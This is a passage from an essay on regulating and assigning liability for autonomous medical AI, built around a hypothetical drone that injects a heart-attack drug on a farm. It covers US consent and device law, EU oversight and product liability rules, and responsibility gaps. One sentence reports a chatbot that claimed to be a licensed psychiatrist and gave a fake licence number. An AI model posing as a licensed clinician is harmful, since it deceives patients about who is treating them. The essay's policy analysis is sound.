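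Texas comes closer by requiring providers to disclose AI used in relation to a health service or treatment no later than the day it begins (Texas Legislature, 2025). In an emergency, they must disclose it as soon as reasonably possible, which could be after the injection. The man would then learn what had treated him too late to refuse. A second Texas law requires practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis or treatment recommendations, with penalties of $5,000 to $250,000 per violation, according to the Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws*.

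Most rules that require patients to consent to AI, rather than just be notified of it, concern mental health. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026) lists new laws in Maine and Colorado that require therapists to get a client's consent before using AI to record or transcribe a session. From January 2027, Arizona will require documented informed consent before any behavioural health service that involves AI. A therapist in Colorado therefore needs written consent to use note-taking software. In Texas, a provider using software that chooses a drug can meet the AI disclosure law with a notice, though ordinary consent law still applies to the drug. Colorado has also narrowed its general AI law, which now largely exempts healthcare providers and FDA-regulated devices.

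### Testing the drone on people who cannot agree

Somebody would have to test the drone before any of these laws mattered, and many of the patients would be unable to consent to research. The eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* sets out the strict conditions under which the FDA allows such trials. An ethics committee has to approve the trial, with the agreement of a licensed doctor who is not taking part in it.

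| Condition | How it applies to a trial of the farm drone |
|---|---|
| The patient's life is in danger, and available treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory. | This is arguable. The drug is proven, but care that can't arrive in time may count as unsatisfactory. |
| The patient's condition prevents consent, and treatment can't wait for a representative. | An unconscious man could qualify. An alert man could not. |
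| Researchers have no reasonable way to identify likely patients in advance. | This is doubtful if the drone serves a few dozen farms whose residents they could visit. |
| Animal and other studies suggest that the patient could benefit directly. | Evidence for the drug exists, but the drone's decisions would need their own. |
| The trial would be impracticable without the exception. | This depends on how much researchers could learn from patients who can consent. |

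Researchers must also consult the community and publish their plans and the risks beforehand and the results afterwards. An independent committee must monitor the data. While treatment could still work, the researchers must try to reach a legal representative or, failing that, a relative who can object. A dispatch centre could phone the man's daughter while the drone was in the air, but if she objected after the link had failed, her objection would not reach the drone.

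Researchers must tell survivors as soon as possible that they were in a trial and can leave it. If a participant dies before anyone reaches the family, the researchers should tell them later, where feasible. FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent Part II* (1996) calls the exception to informed consent narrow, and the agency later clarified that it can't waive the exception's conditions. A nearly identical rule covers research that the FDA doesn't regulate, but UCSF's *Research in Emergency Settings* notes that this rule excludes pregnant women, whom a drone might not be able to identify.

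Researchers could avoid most of these difficulties by enrolling only alert patients, or residents who had agreed in advance. But results from alert patients might not hold for unconscious ones, who can't answer the drone's questions.

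## Who may authorise the machine and who answers for a death

Utah's agreement with Doctronic waives only state rules, so it does not settle whether federal law treats prescribing software as a medical device that needs FDA review, or whether federal law allows software to prescribe at all. Sara Gerke, Ravi Parikh and Glenn Cohen raised both questions in *Utah's Prescription-Renewal Pilot Program*, a 2026 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The answers matter to families because the kind of permission a machine has can affect whom they may sue after a death.

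### When software counts as a medical device

In American law, a product intended to diagnose or treat disease is generally a device unless it is a drug. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that meets four conditions, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains.

| Condition for the exemption | The farm drone |
|---|---|
| The software does not analyse medical images or signals. | It fails, because it reads a heart tracing. |
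| It displays or analyses medical information. | It does this, but it also injects. |
| It supports or advises a health professional. | It fails, because no professional receives the advice. |
| The professional can review the basis for the advice and need not rely mainly on it. | It fails for the same reason. |

Software has to meet all four, so the farm drone is clearly a device. Doctronic's case is less clear. Its software reads pill bottles, not heart tracings, and a doctor still approves each renewal, so the company could argue that it only advises a professional. That argument gets much weaker in phase 2, when prescriptions would go out before a doctor saw them. The software also deals directly with patients, and CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, describes decision software for patients as "generally device territory". Gerke and her colleagues conclude that the system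 "should probably be considered a device", as quoted in gutsandgrowth's *AI Pilot Prescription Renewal in Utah*.

The FDA revised its interpretation of the four conditions in January 2026, in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (FDA, 2026). *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the agency's commissioner presented the change as a way to cut unnecessary regulation, and that the FDA did not ask for public comment first. But Congress wrote the exemption for software that advises a professional, so the FDA can't extend it to a machine that treats patients without one.

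But the FDA can choose not to enforce the law, and it has signalled that it won't intervene in Utah. In Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns*, Gerke says "it all comes down to the FDA". A decision not to enforce is much weaker than an approval, because the FDA has not examined the evidence that the software is safe and could reverse that decision at any time.

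### Whether software can prescribe

Federal law treats a prescription drug as misbranded if it is dispensed without a prescription from a "practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug". Misbranding can bring civil or criminal penalties. Gerke reads "practitioner" as a licensed human. Steinbrook (2026), in *Outrage of the Month*, a column for Public Citizen, considers the point unsettled and thinks Congress or the courts may have to resolve it. The problem hardly arises while a doctor authorises every renewal. Once doctors no longer do so, putting a doctor's name on a prescription the doctor did not write would not obviously solve it.

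The operator of the farm drone might have a better argument. Paramedics often give drugs under a standing order, in which a doctor authorises treatment in advance for any patient who meets set criteria. An A3 drone also injects within limits that doctors set beforehand. But a paramedic is trained, usually licensed, and able to notice signs that the treatment may be wrong for a patient who meets the criteria. It is far from clear that a doctor could address such an order to a machine.

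The U.S. Congress' *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* would let AI qualify as a practitioner if the state involved authorises the system to prescribe and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised it. Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced the bill on 7 January 2025. According to PolicySoup's *H.R. 238 (119th) Bill Overview*, the accepted FDA routes include section 564, which covers emergency use and requires less evidence than full approval.

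LegisLetter's *H.R. 238* (2026) listed no cosponsors for the bill in April, and the bill was still with a House committee in July. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Even if it became law, it would change only who counts as a prescriber, without settling who pays when the prescriber is wrong.

Some states are restricting medical AI instead. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) describes a new California law, AB 1979, that bars AI from independently performing licensed clinical functions. In May 2026, Pennsylvania's medical board accused a company of unauthorised practice because its chatbot had claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and given a fake licence number. Holland & Knight calls this the first such action by a state medical board. The same drone could therefore be legal in Utah but illegal in California.

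### The FDA's latest position on autonomous systems

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) summarises its proposal to judge risk on two scales. One scale measures what the software does, from giving information, through directing an action and acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The other measures how bad the consequences would be if somebody relied on a wrong output.

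Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the agency places software that independently starts a clot-dissolving treatment for stroke above software that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection. The stroke example is very close to the drone's injection. The FDA might also test whether an AI agent pauses for a human before an irreversible action, which the farm drone would fail because it is designed to inject without pausing.

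The FDA would model its evaluation on how doctors qualify. A device would first take standard tests of knowledge and safe behaviour, then have to perform well in conditions closer to real care, such as running alongside doctors who can't see its output. Monitoring would continue after the device went on sale. The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

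Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get through FDA review, strongly favours that trade. It argues that a study before launch tests one version of the software in one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. This is a good argument for a device whose mistakes show up quickly and can be corrected, but monitoring would detect a fatal injection by the farm drone only after the death, if at all. Lenz adds that the FDA has offered similar trades before but been reluctant to make them.

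None of this is policy yet. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says it is for discussion only and does not address whether the agency would need new legal powers. Some lawyers doubt the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports hundreds of public comments. The official in charge wants formal guidance to follow, but Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that it could take months or years.

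The FDA is setting precedents one device at a time. UpDoc (2026), a company in the ADVOCATE programme, has clearance for a system that talks to patients through a language model and adjusts their insulin within physician-approved limits. In September 2026, DreaMed Diabetes' *DreaMed Receives FDA Clearance for MODI* (2026) announced clearance for an app that recommends insulin doses directly to adults with type 2 diabetes, without a clinician approving each change. Both announcements come from the companies. The clearances show that the FDA will accept dosing without a clinician's approval each time when the drug is insulin and the software's task is narrow. With MODI, the patient still decides whether to inject.

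Other parts of the government want to move faster. *US health officials move quickly to deploy medical AI despite concerns* (Jewett) reports that federal health officials are backing AI agents that diagnose and prescribe, and that some of their colleagues think there is too little evidence.

### Human oversight in the European Union

In Europe a medical device needs approval under the Medical Device Regulation. The regulation's highest risk class includes closed-loop systems and automated defibrillators, because their own diagnosis largely determines the treatment. The farm drone would almost certainly be in the same class, and an independent body would have to assess it before sale.

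The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk AI, a category that covers AI medical devices needing such an outside assessment. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
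- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

A separate article requires the organisation using the system to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The Act requires human oversight in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and its setting, but doesn't explicitly forbid a machine from treating alone. On the more natural reading, a drone designed to inject while out of contact could not comply, because limits set in advance are not oversight during use and nobody can reverse an injection. A maker could still argue that strict limits set in advance are proportionate where no radio link exists.

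Article 14 doesn't apply to medical devices yet. Its requirements were due to take effect for them in August 2027, but an amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed the date to 2 August 2028. The European Commission also proposed in December 2025 to stop applying these requirements directly to medical devices, so Article 14 may never apply to them in its present form.

### The man on the farm dies

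Suppose the drone, with permission to operate, injected the man and he died. A post-mortem finds a torn aorta. He had told the dispatcher that the pain came on suddenly, but the drone never received that detail and didn't ask him about it. It injected him at a probability of 0.99. As in the earlier example, his answer would have lowered the probability to 0.85 and stopped the injection.

His daughter can bring two main kinds of claim. For negligence, she must prove that somebody owed her father a duty of care, that they fell short of what a reasonable person in their position would have done, and that this caused his death. For product liability, she must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused his death. In principle she doesn't have to prove that anybody was careless, although American courts often ask questions similar to those in a negligence case when they judge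 a product's design.

American law recognises three kinds of product defect. A drone with a wrongly loaded syringe has a manufacturing defect. A drone that isn't programmed to ask how the pain began may have a design defect. To prove one in many states, the person suing must point to a safer and reasonable alternative design. If the maker knew that the drone could mistake a torn aorta for a heart attack and didn't tell the operator, the drone has a warning defect.

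| Possible defendant | Her best argument | The likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Its dispatcher failed to pass on how the pain began. | The maker's instructions did not ask for that detail. |
| Doctor who set the limits | A reasonable doctor would have required the question before any injection. | The doctor never saw the patient and relied on the maker's tests. |
| Maker | Adding one question would have made the drone safer at almost no cost. | The drone worked as designed and saves more people than it kills. |
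| Supplier of the knowledge base | Its checklist left the question out. | It supplied information, and the maker chose how to use it. |

The daughter's easiest claim is probably against the operator, because an employer is normally liable for its employees' negligence and the dispatcher is an employee. Without the dispatcher's mistake, the claim would be harder. The drone is not an employee or a legal person, so a court could not hold the operator liable for its wrong decision in the same way. The daughter would have to show that the operator itself was at fault, for example for sending the drone beyond radio range, failing to update the database, or letting her father think that a doctor was watching.

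The doctor set the limits months earlier for patients in general and may owe each of them a duty of care, but a court would judge the limits by what was known at the time. A doctor with a live link and three minutes to veto the injection would be much more exposed to liability. Holland & Knight warn that Utah's agreements do not protect anyone from malpractice claims or change the standard of care, so a doctor reviewing prescriptions there remains liable in the ordinary way.

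The maker can reply that a death doesn't prove a defect, since even a perfectly calibrated drone that injects at 99% confidence will be wrong once in every hundred cases. A strong answer is that the drone failed to ask a question that takes seconds and would have reversed this decision. Measuring blood pressure in both arms would be a weaker alternative design to propose. In the earlier example, the readings differ in only 30% of men with a torn aorta, so the check would probably not have saved the patient.

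Makers of prescription drugs and devices can often defend themselves by showing that they warned the doctor, whose job was to pass the warning on. That defence makes little sense for a machine that works without a doctor.

### How approval can block a claim

In the United States, the maker's strongest defence may be FDA approval. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst inside a man's artery. The Supreme Court held that because the device had gone through premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review, federal law blocked state claims that would impose different safety requirements on it. Patients can still sue if the maker broke the FDA's rules. An earlier case, *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), generally allowed claims over devices that reached the market through clearance, a lighter review based on similarity to an existing product.

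Oddly, under this rule, if the FDA had examined the drone thoroughly, the daughter might lose her claim that the drone should have asked about the pain. She would keep the claim if the FDA had merely chosen not to intervene, as it has in Utah. The rule can be defended because a jury sees only the patient who died, while the FDA must also consider the patients the device saves. But the rule depends on the FDA having good evidence. If the agency accepted more uncertainty before approval, patients would carry more of the risk and might still be unable to sue.

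### Who answers for wrong information

Courts have been reluctant to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia and eating poisonous mushrooms. An American appeals court held that the publisher was not liable. It said aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, were different because a pilot uses a chart as a technical tool, much like a compass.

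A medical society that publishes a guideline resembles the publisher of the encyclopedia. A company that sells a file of doses for a drone to give directly would find it harder to claim that it had only shared ideas, because it resembles the maker of the chart.

A company that supplies a general language model is further from the patient. Covington reports that the FDA expects the device maker to evaluate the finished device, including any model it buys. The maker might recover some of its losses from the model's supplier if their contract allows it.

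### Why withholding is cheaper than injecting

Even with a proven defect, the daughter has to prove that the injection killed her father, because he might have died of the torn aorta anyway. The usual civil standard is that the error more likely than not caused the death. Suppose the drug has the same effects as in the earlier examples, and that without it 30 of 100 men with a torn aorta die, compared with 10 of 100 men with a heart attack.

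| | Torn aorta, drug injected | Heart attack, drug withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 100 men | 70 | 10 |
| Deaths that would have happened anyway | 30 | 7 |
| Chance that the error caused a particular death | 57% | 30% |

On these figures alone, all 70 families in the first column could prove causation, including the 30 whose relatives would have died anyway. None of the 10 families in the second column could prove it, although the error killed three of those men. A company that wanted only to avoid paying compensation would therefore withhold the drug, even at a probability of 0.99, where injecting saves about 2.6 more lives per 100 men. Sending no drone would be safer still for the company, since the common law generally imposes no duty to rescue a stranger.

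Some American states reduce this imbalance by compensating patients for a lost chance of survival. The House of Lords, then the highest British court, refused to do so in *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a case about a late cancer diagnosis. If courts compensated for lost chances in both kinds of case, each family would receive damages in proportion to the chance lost, and the company's financial interest would be closer to the patient's interest.

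### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU has rewritten its product liability law to account for software. The new Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Drones that reach the market earlier would stay under the 1985 rules.

The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it is built into a machine or delivered over the internet. It excludes free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially. Information is still not a product, as the EU's Court of Justice had already ruled in 2021 in a case about an Austrian newspaper that advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. But the directive also covers digital services that a product needs in order to work, such as live traffic data for a navigation system. A medical database that feeds the drone's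 decisions could well count as such a service, and its supplier could then be liable alongside the drone's maker.

The daughter would still have to prove the defect, the death and the link between them, but the directive helps her in several ways:

- If she presents a plausible claim, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
- If the maker does not comply, the court presumes that the drone was defective.
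- The court also presumes a defect if the drone broke mandatory safety rules designed to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court presumes the rest.

The maker can try to rebut each presumption. A court may also find a product defective because it comes from the same series as one already proven defective, a principle that the Court of Justice developed in a case about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators. If a fleet of drones runs identical software, one successful claim could make later ones much easier to prove.

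A maker can normally escape liability for a defect that appeared only after the sale. Under the new directive, it can't if it still controlled the software and the defect came from an update or from the lack of an update needed for safety. This would matter if the drone flew with a withdrawn guideline because its library hadn't been updated for six months.

Makers can still defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the danger, although member states may limit this defence. For example, a company whose drones gave flecainide in 1988, before CAST reported its results, could argue that the science of the time supported it. The Court of Justice has held that only accessible knowledge counts, so Hampton's unpublished lorcainide trial would probably not have defeated the defence, but the published reviews of similar drugs might have.

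The directive applies mainly to makers and sellers. Each country's own law still governs claims against a careless operator or doctor. The Commission proposed a second directive to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

### The responsibility gap

Compensation doesn't settle who deserves the blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines which learn can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. He reasoned that we hold people responsible for a machine because they can know and control what it will do, but neither the maker nor the user can fully predict a machine that changes its behaviour through experience. Society must then either give up such machines or accept that nobody is at fault for some of the harm they do.

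Most medical AI now in use does not keep learning between updates, so only a weaker version of Matthias's argument applies to it. Even if the drone's makers have frozen its weights, they may be unable to predict how it will respond to an unusual patient.

Critics deny that a drone's unpredictability removes responsibility. Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that people decide how to share out responsibility for a technology, so any gap would result from their choices, not from the nature of the machine. A company that can't predict what its drone will do knows this when it sends the drone out, so it can answer for that decision, much as a person who keeps a tiger answers for what the tiger does.

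That reply works well when the company ignored a risk it could have measured. It works less well if the company tested the drone carefully, published the error rate and got approval, and a patient then died in a way no test had suggested. The family could still receive compensation under strict liability. But Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), distinguish blame from other things that can be missing after a death, including an explanation to those affected and an accounting to the public. Compensation provides neither, but the company could provide both, even if it was not to blame, provided it kept the evidence.

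Responsibility for the death on the farm is easier to assign than it might seem, because somebody left out the question about the pain and somebody else failed to pass on the answer. The responsibility gap Matthias describes would be more serious if everyone had done their job and the model had misread a correct answer for reasons nobody could find.

### Blame for the nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries about the opposite error. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) she compares the human operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest person, who had little control, and this protects the reputation of the technology and its maker. Her main cases are the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. On Flight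 447, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot switched off, leaving the pilots with a confusing emergency. Many accounts of the crash concentrated on the pilots' mistakes.

American doctors fear the same treatment. In an October 2026 paper on liability, summarised in Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), the American Medical Association warns that doctors could take the blame for AI that they could not adequately oversee or overrule, and that patients might be unable to recover damages for defects in the system. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups of healthcare providers have asked the FDA to make developers responsible, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their products. These groups would clearly benefit from such a rule, but their argument is sound for errors that only the developer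 could have found.

The nearest person can still be partly at fault, and Elish's account does not rule this out. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at her phone. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. That looks like a crumple zone, since Uber had relied on one person to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving. But the driver had a working brake and a clear duty to watch the road. A control-room doctor who approves injections without opening the data would also deserve some blame, though it would be fairer to ask first whether the doctor had the time, information and means to stop the injection.

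Elish also chose her cases to illustrate a pattern, so they can't show how common it is. Even without a doctor on the link, blame in the farm case could fall on many people, including the dispatcher and perhaps the man himself for not repeating what he had said on the phone.

Congress has barely begun to deal with this. In October 2026, Senator Bill Cassidy, who leaves the Senate at the end of the year, released a draft of the PATIENT AI Act. It would have the government hold a public meeting and recommend how to divide liability among providers, insurers, developers and others.

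### A maker that accepts liability

One company has volunteered to take responsibility for its machine, LumineticsCore (originally called IDx-DR), which examines photographs of the retina for eye damage caused by diabetes. In 2018 it became the first autonomous AI diagnostic system that the FDA allowed on the market. Staff at an ordinary clinic take the photographs, and the software decides whether the patient needs to see an eye specialist, without a doctor interpreting the images. In its main trial, which enrolled 900 people, it detected the disease in 87.2% of those who had it and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who didn't.

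Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the software's output when clinics use it properly and for its approved purpose. The company's founder, the eye specialist Michael Abràmoff, has argued that other makers of autonomous AI should do the same, because a family doctor who can't read a retinal photograph can't fairly be held responsible for the result. Accepting liability gives the company a direct financial reason to find its own errors. But a dispute could still depend on whether the clinic used the software properly.

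Doctronic has accepted some liability for treatment. According to Becker's Hospital Review, it has malpractice insurance that holds its software to the same standard as a physician. Doctronic may be accepting less liability than Digital Diagnostics does, because physicians are liable for a wrong decision only if they were careless.

Extending the promise to the farm drone would be much harder. A missed eye disease usually progresses over months or years, so a later test may catch it, but a wrong injection can kill within the hour. Suppose the drone's maker paid $1 million for each death the injection caused. At a 95% probability of a heart attack, 100 injections kill two men, so the cost would average $20,000 per injection. The same injections save nearly three men, but nobody pays the company for saving them, so it might shut down a service that saves lives overall.

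Insurers would also dislike the drones' pattern of losses. In the earlier comparison of 1,000 doctors with 1,000 identical drones, each group caused 20 deaths on average. An insurer could expect to pay about $20 million for the doctors. It would probably pay nothing for the drones, but would have a 5% chance of owing $400 million.

A public fund could spread that risk. Since the 1980s, the United States has put a small tax on each dose of certain vaccines and used the money to compensate people injured by them, without requiring proof that anyone was at fault. A similar charge on each drone flight would fund payments to families whether or not they could identify the defect. But it would weaken makers' incentive to be careful unless those with worse records paid more.

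### What investigators would need

All of these arrangements, apart from a pure no-fault fund, depend on finding out what happened. For the death on the farm, the drone and its operator would need to preserve:

- the raw heart tracing and other sensor signals, because a summary such as "heart attack, 0.99" would hide a loose electrode
- every question the drone asked and every answer it received, as audio where possible
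- the exact versions of the software, model, database and limits, with the names of the people who approved them
- the probability that the drone gave to each serious alternative, including a torn aorta
- the time and content of every message, including the dispatcher's call and the moment when the link failed
- the drug, batch number, dose and time of injection
- the patient's condition afterwards, and the results of a post-mortem examination.

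With these records, investigators could run the same software again and change one fact at a time. If adding the man's description of his pain stopped the injection, that would be much better evidence than an explanation generated afterwards by a language model, which can be convincing without matching how the model reached its decision. Some models can give different results for the same input, so the drone would also have to save the settings that control this variation, or investigators would have to repeat the test many times.

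The AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, but organisations that use them may have to keep the logs for only six months. Under the new Product Liability Directive, a family generally has three years to sue from when it knew or should have known about the harm, the defect and who was responsible. An operator could therefore lawfully delete the logs the family needs as evidence before it has found a lawyer, unless another law requires the operator to keep them longer.

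Someone other than the maker should hold a copy of the drone's records. The hospital in Tyler had no independent way to check AECL's assurances about the Therac-25. A regulator that received the records of every patient who died in a drone's care could have compared the man on the farm with earlier patients and checked whether the question about the pain had been left out in their cases too.
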